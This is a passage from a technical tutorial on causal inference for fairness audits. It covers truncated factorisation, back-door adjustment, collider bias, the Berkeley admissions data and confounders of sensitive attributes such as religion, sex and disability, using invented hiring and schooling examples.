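| Richer (0) | Yes (1) | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Richer (0) | No (0) | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
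| Poorer (1) | Yes (1) | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.075 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Poorer (1) | No (0) | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.035 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| Total | | 0.31 | 0.45 |

Each product multiplies the share of applicants from the region, the share of those applicants who would have that level of schooling, and their chance of an offer. The total effect is 0.31 − 0.45 = −0.14, or −14 percentage points.

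Pearl points out that an analyst can write down such a sum knowing only the parents of each variable, without first deciding which variables are confounders and which are mediators. Region keeps its original distribution because religion is not among its parents. Religion is a parent of the degree, so the distribution of the degree changes with religion. An analyst who mistakenly gave the degree its original distribution, with 45% graduates whatever the religion, would be using a different formula and would miss the effect of religion on education.

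If we add the two rows for each region, the degree drops out of the calculation, leaving back-door adjustment, which averages over region. Under do(A=1), the result is half of 40% plus half of 22%, the offer rates of minority applicants from the two regions.

### Dividing by the factor instead

Leaving a factor out of a product is the same as dividing the product by it. Pearl writes the formula in this form in his 1995 paper:

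P(v | do(A=a)) = P(v) / P(a | parents of A), for combinations v in which A=a

All other combinations have probability 0. In the hiring example, the divisor is P(a | c), the chance that someone from region c has religion a.

In practice, this means weighting each applicant who actually has religion a. In the richer region, 20% of people belong to the minority, so each minority applicant counts 1 / 0.2 = 5 times. In the poorer region, 80% do, so each counts 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times. The 100 minority applicants from the richer region now stand for 500 people, as do the 400 from the poorer region. Their 40 offers in the richer region become 200 and their 88 in the poorer region become 110, which makes 310 offers per 1,000 people, or 31%. For the majority, the 216 offers in the richer region count 1.25 times and the 36 in the poorer region count 5 times, which makes 270 + 180 = 450 offers per 1,000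 people, or 45%.

The ordinary conditional probability differs from this only in the divisor. For the distribution among actual minority applicants, we divide by P(A=1), which is 0.5, so every minority applicant counts twice. The 128 offers become 256 per 1,000, the observed rate of 25.6%. This division keeps the regional mix of the actual minority, whereas the truncated formula restores the mix of the whole applicant pool by dividing by the minority's share in each region.

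This version requires less knowledge of how people get degrees and jobs. The analyst needs to know how religion depends on region, and can take everything else directly from the records. The formula also makes the role of positivity obvious, as the statistician James Robins observed in his published reply to Pearl. If nobody in a region belongs to the minority, the formula divides by zero. Very small shares are also a problem. If only 1% of people in the richer region belonged to the minority, each of them would count 100 times, and a few unusual applicants could change the result considerably.

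### What else the model identifies

The same derivation works for variables other than religion. In a Markovian model, we can remove the factor for any variable or group of variables and compute the remaining factors from the records. Pearl therefore states that all causal effects are identifiable in such a model. This holds if the records cover every variable in the graph and every factor that the calculation requires is defined. Positivity ensures the second condition.

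For instance, a university might ask what would happen if every applicant had a degree. Removing the factors for both religion and degree gives

P(y | do(A=a, M=1)) = sum over c of P(c) × P(y | a, M=1, c)

The offer rate would be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 55% if everyone were a minority graduate and 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 65% if everyone were a majority graduate. Giving everyone a degree would therefore leave the religious minority at a disadvantage of 10 percentage points. This equals the direct effect because the invented employer penalises minority religion equally at both levels of schooling.

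These results describe populations and do not determine what would have happened to a particular applicant. Consider minority applicants from the poorer region without a degree. They get an offer if U_Y is below 0.1. If they belonged to the majority and had the same schooling, they would get one if U_Y were below 0.2. In this model, 10% of them lose an offer because of their religion, and none gain one. But we could change the rule for these minority applicants so that they get an offer if U_Y is 0.9 or higher. Their chance of an offer would still be 10%, and every interventional probability would stay the same, but 20% of them would now lose an offer because of their religion and another 10% would gain one.

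The two models have the same graph and produce the same records. Even a randomised trial could not tell them apart, because nobody can observe the same applicant under both religions. An auditor estimating the employer's average effect on a group does not need to choose between them. Answering a rejected applicant who asks "would I have got this job otherwise?" requires stronger assumptions than the truncated factorisation formula uses.

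### When the attribute has no causes in the graph

If no arrow points into the attribute, the calculation becomes trivial. An attribute without parents has the factor P(a), so the division form gives

P(v | do(A=a)) = P(v) / P(a) = P(v | a), for combinations v in which A=a

This is the ordinary distribution among people who have the attribute. Summing over everything except the outcome gives P(y | do(A=a)) = P(y | a), so the total effect equals the observed gap.

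The auditor can compute the total effect without recording any mediators, however many there are and whatever the pattern of arrows among them. Makhlouf and colleagues likewise conclude that mediators do not affect whether a total effect is identifiable in a Markovian model.

The equality P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x) also holds when the attribute has causes, provided that they affect the outcome only through the attribute. Sex is close to this case, because the chromosome that determines it affects most outcomes only through sex. Pearl derives the equality for a simple chain of three variables in which the treatment has a parent.

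The formula can give the wrong effect if an analyst, for convenience, draws the sensitive attribute without incoming arrows. Suppose the employer had never recorded region, and an analyst drew a graph with religion, degree and offer, in which religion has no parents. In the files, 34% of minority applicants have a degree, and 90 of these 170 graduates and 38 of the 330 others got an offer. The formula then gives 0.18 + 0.076 = 25.6% for do(A=1) and 0.384 + 0.12 = 50.4% for the majority. The analyst would report a total effect of −24.8 points instead of −14.

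No one could detect the mistake from the three columns, because the smaller graph has an arrow between every pair of variables and so fits any records. The calculation also looks as thorough as the correct one, since it accounts for the degree and sums over its values. The only error is the assumption that religion and job offers have no common cause.

Paul Rosenbaum, a statistician who also replied to Pearl's 1995 paper, gave a medical example of the same problem. In 1976 Cameron and Pauling compared cancer patients who had received vitamin C with untreated patients. They had not assigned the treatment at random, but they believed the two groups were practically comparable and concluded that the vitamin prolonged survival. A later randomised trial found no evidence of this. Rosenbaum represented both studies with the same graph, a single arrow from treatment to survival. Random assignment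 justified leaving out arrows into the treatment in the trial, whereas the only justification in the earlier study was the researchers' belief that the groups were comparable.

Rosenbaum described Pearl's definition of a causal effect as an "enormous web of assumptions" and argued that an assumption is no basis for a conclusion unless something supports it. He is right that drawing a graph doesn't provide that support. But researchers who avoid graphs also need support for their assumptions. Cameron and Pauling used no graph, yet they assumed ignorability when they treated their groups as comparable, and that assumption failed. A graph at least lets critics see which arrows are missing and ask why.

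### Where the formula comes from

The calculation is older than the theory behind it. Wang and colleagues trace the version with a single set of background variables to the 19th century, citing Neison (1844). Epidemiologists call it direct standardisation. To compare deaths in two towns, for example, they apply each town's death rate at each age to the same age distribution, so that a town does not look unhealthy just because its residents are old.

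The idea of representing an intervention by deleting an equation came from economics. Pearl credits Strotz and Wold, who proposed it explicitly in 1960.

Robins (1986), in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, developed the general formula for a problem in occupational health. Workers who become ill often leave hazardous jobs, so those with the longest exposure can appear surprisingly healthy. Earlier exposure affects a worker's health, which in turn affects later exposure. Health is therefore both a mediator and a confounder, and neither ignoring it nor simply controlling for it gives the right answer. Robins's formula deals with this by giving health, at each point in time, the distribution it would have after the exposure up to then. He called it the g-computation algorithm formula, now usually shortened to g-formula.

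Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved the result for causal graphs in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993) and called it the Manipulation Theorem. According to Pearl, they reported that the statistician Stephen Fienberg had independently conjectured the formula in a seminar in 1991. Pearl derived it from structural equations, and the name "truncated factorisation" comes from his work.

Accounts of who deserves credit for the formula differ slightly. Wang and colleagues, who include Robins, write that Robins introduced it and that the others rediscovered it independently, while Pearl describes it as implicit in Robins's work. *An Efficient Algorithm for Computing Interventional Distributions in Latent Variable Causal Models* (2012) notes that the formula is compatible with all the causal frameworks then in use.

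The premises differ slightly. Robins requires that the treatment be as good as random given the recorded past, that people's observed outcomes be the ones they would have had if assigned the treatment they actually received, and that positivity hold. In his reply to Pearl, he objected that structural equations for a whole graph treat every variable in it as manipulable, including age and sex. His own version requires this only of the treatment. That makes it easier to defend in a drug trial where sex is a background variable, but it must still treat sex as manipulable when sex is the attribute whose effect is in question.

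## Back-door adjustment: which variables to average over

The truncated factorisation formula has a factor for every variable except the sensitive attribute, so an analyst who applies it directly needs data on all the variables. Back-door adjustment usually needs far fewer. The analyst divides people into strata that share certain characteristics, such as region of birth, compares people with different values of the attribute within each stratum, and then averages over the strata. Choosing the characteristics is hard because some choices create a distortion instead of removing one.

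### From the truncated formula to a weighted average

We start from the version of the formula that divides by the attribute's factor. Let C stand for the parents of A, and R for everything else apart from A and the outcome Y. For combinations with A=a, the formula reads

P(c, r, y | do(A=a)) = P(a, c, r, y) / P(a | c)

The divisor does not contain r. If we add up the probabilities over all values of R, only the numerator changes, and R disappears from it:

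P(c, y | do(A=a)) = P(a, c, y) / P(a | c)

By the rules of probability, P(a, c, y) = P(c) × P(a | c) × P(y | a, c). The factor P(a | c) cancels, which leaves P(y | a, c) × P(c). Adding up over the values of C then gives the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(A=a)) = sum over c of P(y | a, c) × P(c)

The data therefore need to include only the attribute, its parents and the outcome. Mediators have dropped out of the formula, and so have any hidden variables that are not parents of the attribute, because R may include unrecorded variables. Makhlouf and colleagues cite this result as a theorem of Pearl's, under which the total effect of the attribute is identified if the data include all its parents, even when other variables in the graph share hidden causes.

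In the hiring example, region is the only parent of religion, and the offer rates in the four strata are:

| Region of birth | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Richer | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Poorer | 0.36 | 0.22 |

Half of all applicants come from each region, so the back-door formula gives 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.31 for the minority and 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.45 for the majority. The truncated factorisation formula gives the same values.

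The observed offer rate is an average of the same four numbers with different weights:

P(y | a) = sum over c of P(y | a, c) × P(c | a)

Here each religious group keeps its own regional mix. The minority's rate is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.22 = 0.256, and the majority's is 0.8 × 0.54 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.504, a difference of −24.8 points. Replacing P(c | a) with P(c) alone changes this difference to −14 points.

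### How a set of variables blocks a path

The parents of the attribute are not always the best variables to average over, and the data often lack one of them. To find alternatives, we have to trace how association travels along the paths of the graph. How it travels depends on the variables in the middle of each path, which are of three kinds.

In a chain such as A → M → Y, association passes through the middle variable. Religion and job offers are associated through the degree, but this path adds no association among people with the same degree.

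In a fork, the middle variable is a common cause. Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki (2023), in *Dissecting Causal Biases*, imagine a hiring system suspected of favouring one political belief. Richer candidates tend to be more conservative, and they went to more reputable universities and took expensive courses. Conservatives are therefore selected more often even if the system ignores politics, but this association disappears among equally rich candidates.

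A collider, by contrast, blocks association along a path unless the analyst conditions on it. Comparing only graduates, for example, conditions on M and opens the path A → M ← C → Y. Conditioning on a descendant of a collider has a similar, usually weaker effect. An analyst who studied only members of an alumni association would be studying only graduates, even without selecting on graduation directly.

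Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects*, combine these cases into one rule. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains

- a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z, or
- a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants is in Z.

One such place anywhere on the path is enough. A path that Z does not block is open.

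The hiring graph has five paths between religion and the offer. Two are causal, A → Y and A → M → Y, and together they carry the total effect. Two others, A ← C → Y and A ← C → M → Y, are back-door paths because they begin with an arrow into religion, and the association they carry is confounding. The fifth, A → M ← C → Y, begins with an arrow out of religion but is not causal, and the collider M blocks it. Averaging over region closes both back-door paths and leaves the other three unchanged, so the remaining association is the total effect.

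### The two clauses of the back-door criterion

Pearl's back-door criterion turns this into a test for any graph. A set Z passes if

1. no variable in Z is a descendant of A, and
2. Z blocks every back-door path from A to Y.

If Z passes, we can put it in the place of the parents in the adjustment formula.

The first clause excludes descendants of the attribute. A descendant may be a mediator, and holding it fixed removes part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. It may also be a collider between the attribute and another cause of the outcome, in which case averaging over it opens a closed path. The second clause addresses confounding by ruling out sets that leave a back-door path open, including those that open one by conditioning on a collider.

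The proof uses each clause once. We begin with the formula for the parents C and split every stratum further by the values of Z:

P(y | do(A=a)) = sum over c of P(y | a, c) × P(c)

= sum over c and z of P(y | a, c, z) × P(z | a, c) × P(c)

By the first clause, Z contains no consequences of A. Once we know the parents of A, its value therefore tells us nothing more about Z, and P(z | a, c) equals P(z | c). By the second clause, the parents of A have no open route to the outcome once we know A and Z, so P(y | a, c, z) equals P(y | a, z). This gives

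= sum over c and z of P(y | a, z) × P(z | c) × P(c)

= sum over z of P(y | a, z) × P(z)

because adding up P(z | c) × P(c) over c gives P(z).

The parents of A appear in the proof but not in the result, so the files need not contain them. Suppose the village where an applicant's grandparents lived determined both the family's religion and the region where they later settled, and no employer asks about the village. The village is then a hidden parent of religion. If it affects degrees and offers only through religion and region, averaging over region blocks every back-door path, and the total effect is still identified.

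### A collider older than the attribute

Many analysts try to satisfy the criterion by holding fixed every variable determined before the attribute, which meets the first clause but can violate the second. Makhlouf and colleagues discuss a graph that shows how this happens, and a second invented employer illustrates the resulting error.

This employer also has 1,000 applicants, and it takes no account of religion. Half of the applicants have grandparents who belonged to the minority (C1=1). Half have a parent who worked in the industry (C2=1), and the two facts are unrelated. Of those with minority grandparents, 80% belong to the minority themselves, compared with 20% of the others. Because contacts help, 70% of applicants with a parent in the industry get an offer, compared with 30% of the rest. The town's harbour district contains the minority's main place of worship and the industry's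 workshops. Every family with either connection lived there when the applicant was born (W=1), and no other family did.

The arrow from religion to the offer has no effect here, and the only other path between them is A ← C1 → W ← C2 → Y. The district, W, is a collider on this path, so the path is blocked and no adjustment is necessary. Of the 500 applicants in each group, minority and majority, 250 get an offer, so the observed gap is zero, which is the correct total effect.

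Now suppose an auditor averages over district because birthplace was the confounder at the first employer. The district had 450 minority and 300 majority applicants, and 250 in each group had a parent in the industry. The offer rates there are 52.2% and 63.3%, a gap of −11.1 points. Outside the district, both groups have a rate of 30%. Since three quarters of all applicants come from the district, the adjusted gap is −8.3 points, and the auditor reports discrimination even though the employer never looked at religion. This gap appears because a majority applicant from the district usually had no minority grandparents, so the family must have lived there for the work.

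Makhlouf and colleagues also discuss a graph with one more arrow, from W to A. In this story, children who grow up in the district sometimes adopt the religion of their neighbours. Say that 40% of the district's applicants without minority grandparents now belong to the minority, and leave all other probabilities unchanged. A second back-door path, A ← W ← C2 → Y, is now open. The adjusted gaps, in percentage points, are:

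| Variables averaged over | District does not affect religion | District affects religion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +4.0 |
| C1 | 0 | +4.8 |
| W | −8.3 | −6.0 |
| C1 and W | 0 | 0 |
| C2, alone or with any of the others | 0 | 0 |

The true effect is zero throughout. In the graph with the extra arrow, averaging over W closes the new path but opens the old one, so an auditor who does this replaces an error in the minority's favour with a larger error against it. Averaging over C1 as well closes the old path again. Averaging over C2 alone leaves both paths closed, although C2 is not a parent of religion.

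Makhlouf and colleagues give nearly the same lists of valid sets, but omit the pair C1 and C2, which is valid in both graphs. They also advise against adjusting where there is a collider. This is too strict as a general rule, because several of their own valid sets contain the collider W together with a variable that closes the path that adjusting for W opens.

One step in their treatment of the graph with the extra arrow needs correcting. To show that averaging over all three variables agrees with the truncated factorisation formula, they replace P(y | a, w, c1, c2) with P(y | a, c2), saying that Y is independent of W, and of C1, given A. This is false, since among majority applicants in the example, 62% of those from the district get an offer, compared with 30% of those from elsewhere. Y is independent of W and C1 given both A and C2. Because C2 is also held fixed at that point, the replacement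 is still valid and the final formula is right.

Shpitser and colleagues prove a result that an analyst can use without knowing exactly how the background variables affect one another. If any valid set exists among the recorded variables, then all recorded causes of the attribute or the outcome, direct or indirect, also form a valid set, except those on a causal path from the attribute to the outcome. In the graph without the extra arrow, the district causes neither religion nor offers, so this rule leaves it out. The rule does not establish that a valid set exists. Deciding which variables cause race or religion requires knowledge of families and history.

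### Holding the degree fixed

The first employer's files include the degree, and an auditor may think it fair to compare only equally qualified people. Averaging over both region and degree gives a gap of −10 points, which is the direct effect of religion.

This number is the right one for an auditor checking whether the employer treats equally qualified people alike, but it isn't the total effect of religion because it leaves out the 4 points that come from religion's effect through the degree.

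The adjustment yields the direct effect only because the auditor also held region fixed. Averaging over the degree alone gives −15.7 points, which is neither the total effect nor the direct effect, because doing so leaves the path A ← C → Y open and also opens the path through the collider.

A hidden common cause of the mediator and the outcome causes a similar problem. If ambition helps people both to finish a degree and to impress an interviewer, minority graduates may be more ambitious on average than majority graduates, because they had more obstacles to overcome. Comparing minority graduates with majority graduates would then make the employer look fairer than it is.

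### The Berkeley admissions of 1973

The best-known dispute about a comparison of this kind concerns graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. For autumn 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied, and the university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. Sutherland (2018), in *What data does not tell us*, recounts that the university was worried about lawsuits and bad publicity, so it asked Peter Bickel, a professor of statistics, to examine the figures. He found little sign of prejudice within individual departments, and those that did favour one sex more often favoured women.

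Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications:

| Department | Admission rate, women | Admission rate, men | Female applicants | Male applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
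| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |
| All six | 30% | 45% | 1,835 | 2,691 |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments but at a much lower rate overall. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, arises because about half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, while 93% of the women applied to the other four.

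Freedman and colleagues then weight each department's admission rates by its total number of applicants, using the same weights for both sexes. This gives 39% for men and 43% for women, and they conclude that any bias ran against the men. Their calculation is the adjustment formula with the department in the place of region:

sum over d of P(y | a, d) × P(d)

The arithmetic is the same as in the hiring example, but the graph is different. In the hiring example, region affects religion. In the usual graph of the Berkeley case, sex affects the choice of department, which affects admission, so department is a mediator and fails the first clause of the back-door criterion. The comparison by department therefore does not estimate the total effect of sex. If nothing confounds sex and admission among the applicants, the total effect in these six departments is the observed gap of 15 points against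 women.

The 4 points in favour of women can at most describe a direct effect, and the size of that effect depends on how we weight the departments. Women have an advantage of about 7 points if we weight departments by where the men applied, but the two sexes are level if we weight them by where the women applied. Nearly all of the women's advantage comes from department A, to which few women applied.

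Interpreting any of these numbers as a direct effect also requires that department choice and the admission decision have no common cause. Bickel and the statistician William Kruskal discussed one possible common cause, the applicant's state of residence. If residence affected both, department would be a collider on the path sex → department ← residence → admission, and comparing applicants within departments would open that path.

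Bickel's analysis is good evidence about how departments treated their applicants. It can't show that being a woman had no effect on getting a place, because he traced the overall gap to upbringing and schooling that steered women towards crowded fields.

### The complete criterion

*On efficient adjustment in causal graphs* (2020) defines a valid adjustment set as one for which the adjustment formula gives the correct causal effect under every distribution compatible with the graph. Every set that satisfies the back-door criterion is valid, but so are some sets that don't.

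Shpitser and colleagues illustrate this with a drug, a medical outcome and long-term alcohol abuse, where researchers do not know whether the drinking came before or after the drug. If it came before, it is a confounder, and they need to average over it. If it came after, it is a descendant of the drug and fails the first clause, but it was too late to influence the outcome, which doctors measured soon after giving the drug. Averaging over it would then do no harm, because P(y | a, z) would equal P(y | a) and the weighted average would be P(y | a), the correct answer. The researchers can therefore adjust for drinking without knowing which came first.

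The first clause of the back-door criterion excludes all consequences of the attribute, when only some of them cause trouble. Shpitser and colleagues replace it with a narrower one and extend the second clause. For a single attribute, their adjustment criterion requires that

1. no variable in Z lies on a causal path from A to Y or descends from a variable on such a path, not counting A itself, and
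2. Z blocks every non-causal path between A and Y.

The extension in the second clause matters because non-causal paths can begin with an arrow out of the attribute, such as A → M ← C → Y. The back-door criterion does not need to mention these paths. Each contains a collider that descends from the attribute, and the criterion's first clause keeps such colliders and their descendants out of Z, so these paths are already blocked.

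The criterion is complete, meaning that the adjustment formula holds in every model with a given graph if and only if Z satisfies the criterion. When Z violates it, the formula can still hold in some of those models. For example, if a degree made no difference to job offers, averaging over region and degree would still give the total effect of religion, but the graph alone does not guarantee this.

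In practice, an analyst loses little by using the simpler back-door criterion instead of the complete one. Shpitser and colleagues prove that removing any consequences of the attribute from a valid set leaves a set that satisfies the back-door criterion. So if any set of the available variables satisfies the complete criterion, some set of them also satisfies the back-door criterion.

They also connect adjustment to ignorability. If ignorability holds within each stratum of Z, the potential outcome Y_a satisfies

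P(Y_a=y) = sum over z of P(Y_a=y | z) × P(z)

= sum over z of P(Y_a=y | a, z) × P(z)

= sum over z of P(y | a, z) × P(z)

The second line uses ignorability, and the third uses the fact that people with A=a experience Y_a. Shpitser and colleagues also show the converse. If the adjustment formula is right in every model with a given graph, then ignorability within the strata of Z holds in every such model. An analyst who adjusts without drawing a graph is therefore not relying on a weaker assumption.

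### Why valid sets differ in precision

With unlimited data, all valid sets give the same answer. With 1,000 applicants, some give a much noisier one. Henckel, Perković and Maathuis (2019), in *Graphical criteria for efficient total effect estimation via adjustment*, explain why for linear models, in which the analyst estimates the effect by regressing the outcome on the attribute and the adjustment set. In large samples, the variance of the estimate is approximately

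(1 / number of records) × (variance of Y left over given A and Z) / (variance of A left over given Z)

Adjusting for a variable that helps to predict the outcome makes the numerator smaller and the estimate more precise. Adjusting for one that helps to predict the attribute makes the denominator smaller and the estimate less precise, because it leaves few people who differ in the attribute but are otherwise alike. A confounder does both, but the analyst still has to include enough confounders to block the back-door paths. Once those paths are blocked, it is useful to add other causes of the outcome but harmful to add variables related only to the attribute.

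Henckel and colleagues measured the difference on a graph with one confounder, one further cause of the treatment and one further cause of the outcome. They drew the strengths of the arrows at random six times. Adjusting for the confounder and the other cause of the outcome gave the lowest variance every time. Adjusting for the two parents of the treatment gave a variance 1.5 to 5.7 times as large, so matching the precision would take almost six times as many records in the worst case. Adjusting for the parents of the attribute, with which the derivation of the adjustment formula begins, is therefore safe but often requires more data than necessary.

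The graph also determines which valid set gives the most precise estimate. To find it, one first lists every variable on a causal path from the attribute to the outcome, including the outcome but not the attribute. The set contains all parents of the listed variables, except the attribute, the listed variables themselves and their descendants. Henckel and colleagues prove that if any valid set exists and the attribute can affect the outcome, this set is valid, and that in linear models no other valid set gives a smaller variance in large samples. *Efficient adjustment sets for population average treatment effect estimation* (2019) extends the result to models that need not be linear.

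For the first employer, the list is the degree and the offer. Their parents are region, religion and the degree, and only region is left after the removals. For the second employer, the recipe gives C2, the parent in the industry, whether or not the district affects religion. If it does, averaging over C2 with 1,000 applicants gives an estimate that is typically off by about 2.9 points. Averaging over the two parents of religion, C1 and W, raises this error to 3.6 points, and an auditor would need about 55% more applicants to bring it back down to 2.9.

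Choosing variables one at a time can go wrong. Henckel and colleagues warn that adding a variable to one set may improve the estimate while adding it to another may worsen it, and that removing a variable to gain precision may leave a back-door path open. For some pairs of valid sets, the graph does not determine which gives the more precise estimate, because that depends on how strong the effects are.

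The choice of variables is simpler when the attribute has no causes in the graph. Henckel and colleagues show that in a linear model, adding variables that the attribute does not affect can then only maintain or improve precision in large samples. Sex nearly fits this case. A researcher studying its effect on income at age 30 does not need to adjust for the parents' income at the time of conception, but doing so makes the estimate more precise because parental income helps predict the child's later income.

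## Which variables confound a sensitive attribute?

Applying the back-door criterion requires a causal graph, and for a sensitive attribute, drawing that graph is most of the difficulty. Personnel files, loan applications and court records mainly describe adults, listing their education, occupation, income, address and criminal record, which all come long after a person's sex, race or religious upbringing. A confounder has to cause the attribute or share a cause with it, and a conviction at 25 can't affect anyone's race at birth. Variables like these are usually mediators, which the back-door criterion excludes from adjustment.

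Researchers often adjust for intermediate outcomes anyway. An essay in Phenomenal World (2020) describes studies that adjust for racial differences in housing, education and health to isolate a "direct effect" of race on, for example, police violence, although these differences are themselves intermediate outcomes. Researchers can also adjust out of habit. Nuru-Jeter, Michaels and colleagues (2018) reviewed 836 empirical studies from one epidemiology journal in *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*. Of these studies, 62% controlled for race, socioeconomic position or both, and only about a third of those that did gave a reason.

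### A test based on timing

An analyst can sort the columns of a file by asking four questions about each:

1. When did the person's value of the attribute become final?
2. Was the fact in this column already true by then?
3. If so, did it influence the attribute, or did something earlier influence both?
4. Does it affect the outcome by any route that bypasses the attribute?

The second question is when the fact became true, which may be long before it was recorded on a form. A job applicant may report their region of birth at age 30, but it was settled before their religious upbringing. Their present address comes after that upbringing and cannot be one of its causes. The address may still correlate with region of birth strongly enough to serve as a proxy for it, but adjusting for the address closes the back-door path only partly and may also remove some of the effect, because religion can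 influence where people live.

Imagining that the earlier fact had been different helps answer the third question. If an applicant's family had lived in the other region, the child might have grown up in a different religion, so region counts as a cause of religion. If the parents had been richer, the chance of having a boy or a girl would almost certainly have been the same, so parental wealth does not count as a cause of sex. The fourth question rules out causes of the attribute that have no separate effect on the outcome, since adjusting for them only makes the estimate less precise.

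A column that passes all four questions lies on a back-door path. The analyst still has to check the whole set of columns against the back-door criterion, because a variable determined before the attribute can be a collider, like the harbour district in the second invented example.

*Jay S. Kaufman on The Race Variable* describes a study of US emergency-room visits in 2022, in which staff both restrained and sedated 1.9% of Black patients and 1.0% of white patients. The odds were therefore about 90% higher for Black patients, but the researchers reported 30% because they had adjusted for age, sex, weight, the location of the incident, how urban the area was, and alcohol or drug use. None of these could have caused a patient's race, and weight, location and drug use may well be consequences of it, so the 30% can't be read as the total effect of race. Kaufman, an epidemiologist, says that adjusting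 for a factor "excuses" it, and he asks whether a difference in drug use between groups should be excused.

An adjustment of that kind can be reasonable if the aim is to define an unfair disparity. *Evaluating Effects of Multilevel Interventions on Disparity in Health and Healthcare Decisions* considers patients with high blood pressure, among whom Black participants are often younger than white ones and younger adults more often get their blood pressure under control. Comparing people of similar age keeps this advantage from hiding the barriers that Black patients face. The choice of variables here depends on a judgement about what equity means, whereas for a total effect it depends on how the variables are causally related.

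### Religion, disability and age

Children get their religion mainly from their parents, whose religion can also affect the children's prospects in other ways. For example, if employers discriminated against the parents too, the family had less money for schooling. Parental religion can therefore confound the effect of the child's religion even among people from the same region.

Adjusting for parental religion can make the estimate much less precise. Suppose half of the parents belong to the minority and 95% of children in both regions keep their parents' religion. Only the other 5% make it possible to compare people of different religions whose parents had the same religion. In the variance formula of Henckel and colleagues, the remaining variance of religion falls from 0.16 after adjusting for region to 0.0475 after also adjusting for parental religion. Unless parental religion also helps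 to predict job offers, the analyst needs about 3.4 times as many applicants for the same precision.

People sometimes change their religion because of marriage, migration or university, so it matters which point in time the attribute refers to. If the question is about the religion someone grew up in, a degree comes later and is a mediator. If it is about religion on the day of the application, the degree may have come first and led the person to stop believing, in which case it is a confounder. Where childhood religion affects education and education affects adult religion, a graph without cycles needs separate variables for religion in childhood and in adulthood. Race rarely raises this problem. Benmarhnia, Hajat and Kaufman (2021), in *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research*, argue that racial and ethnic categories, unlike religious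 ones, are fixed at birth, though they add that Jewish identity blurs the distinction.

Disability can begin at any age, so its causes may include much of a person's earlier life. Poverty damages health, and dangerous jobs injure people. Take 2,000 workers, half in heavy manual jobs and half in offices. By the age of 50, 20% of the manual workers and 5% of the office workers have a disability. At 55, the share out of work is:

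| Job before any disability | Not disabled | Disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 20% | 40% |
| Office | 10% | 30% |

Disability raises the chance of being out of work by 20 percentage points, whether the person's earlier job was manual or non-manual. The observed gap is 23.4 points because disabled people more often come from manual jobs, which carry a higher risk of unemployment regardless of disability. Averaging the effect over the earlier job types gives the correct 20 points.

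Many surveys record only a person's current or most recent job, which may be a consequence of their disability. For example, a builder with a back injury might take a badly paid desk job and lose it a year later. The building job is a confounder, but adjusting for the desk job would hide part of the injury's effect. An analyst therefore needs a dated work history and, if health and work keep affecting each other over the years, a method such as Robins's g-formula.

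Age has a simpler cause, the date of birth, but an analyst cannot adjust for it using a single survey. In a 2026 survey, people aged 60 were born in about 1966 and people aged 30 in about 1996. The older group went to school when fewer people attended university, which affects their job prospects whatever their age. The analyst would need 60-year-olds born in 1996 to separate the effect of age from that of birth cohort, but there are none, so positivity fails completely.

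Repeating the survey over several decades helps less than one might expect. It allows a comparison of people born in 1966 at the ages of 30 and 60, but the labour market changed in between. Suppose the outcome depends on all three in a straight line:

Y = α × age + β × birth year + γ × survey year

Since age equals survey year minus birth year, adding any number k to the slopes on age and birth year (α and β) and subtracting it from the slope on survey year (γ) leaves every prediction unchanged. The data therefore can't determine the three slopes, however many surveys there are, so the analyst has to assume something about one of them. An experiment that changes the date of birth on a CV avoids this problem, but it measures only how an employer responds to an applicant's apparent age.

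### Sex and parents who want a son

Sex at conception is nearly random, so there are usually no confounders to adjust for. However, parents who want a son can create an association between a child's sex and the family in two ways, one of which calls for adjustment while the other calls for not adjusting.

In the first, parents keep having children until a boy arrives. Suppose 800 couples stop at their first son or after three children, and each birth is a boy or a girl with equal chances. Then 400 couples have a boy and stop. Of the other 400, 200 have a boy second, and of the remaining 200, 100 have a boy third. This makes 700 boys and 700 girls:

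| Children in the family | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| One | 400 | 0 |
| Two | 200 | 200 |
| Three | 100 | 500 |

Girls have 1.7 siblings on average and boys have 0.6. Suppose that 90% of only children finish secondary school and that each sibling lowers a child's chance by 10 percentage points, because the parents' money is split among more children. Then 84.3% of boys and 72.9% of girls finish, a gap of 11.4 percentage points.

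Family size looks like a confounder here because it describes the parents, correlates with the child's sex and affects schooling. If an analyst compares girls and boys from families of the same size, the schooling gap disappears, and the parents' preference for sons appears not to harm girls.

Counting older and younger siblings separately exposes the mistake. Boys and girls both have 0.57 older siblings on average, so the entire difference comes from younger siblings. Boys have none because their parents stopped, while girls average 1.14 because their parents tried again. The extra siblings are a consequence of the child being a girl, so the 11.4 points are the average effect of one child's sex on that child's schooling, and the analyst should not adjust for family size. Adjusting for the number of older siblings is harmless and may improve precision.

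In the second case, some parents abort female foetuses. Suppose 1,000 children are born to parents who strongly prefer sons and 1,000 to parents who don't. In the first group, 60% of the children are boys, and 80% of the boys but only 60% of the girls finish school. In the second group, half the children are boys, and 90% of each sex finish school.

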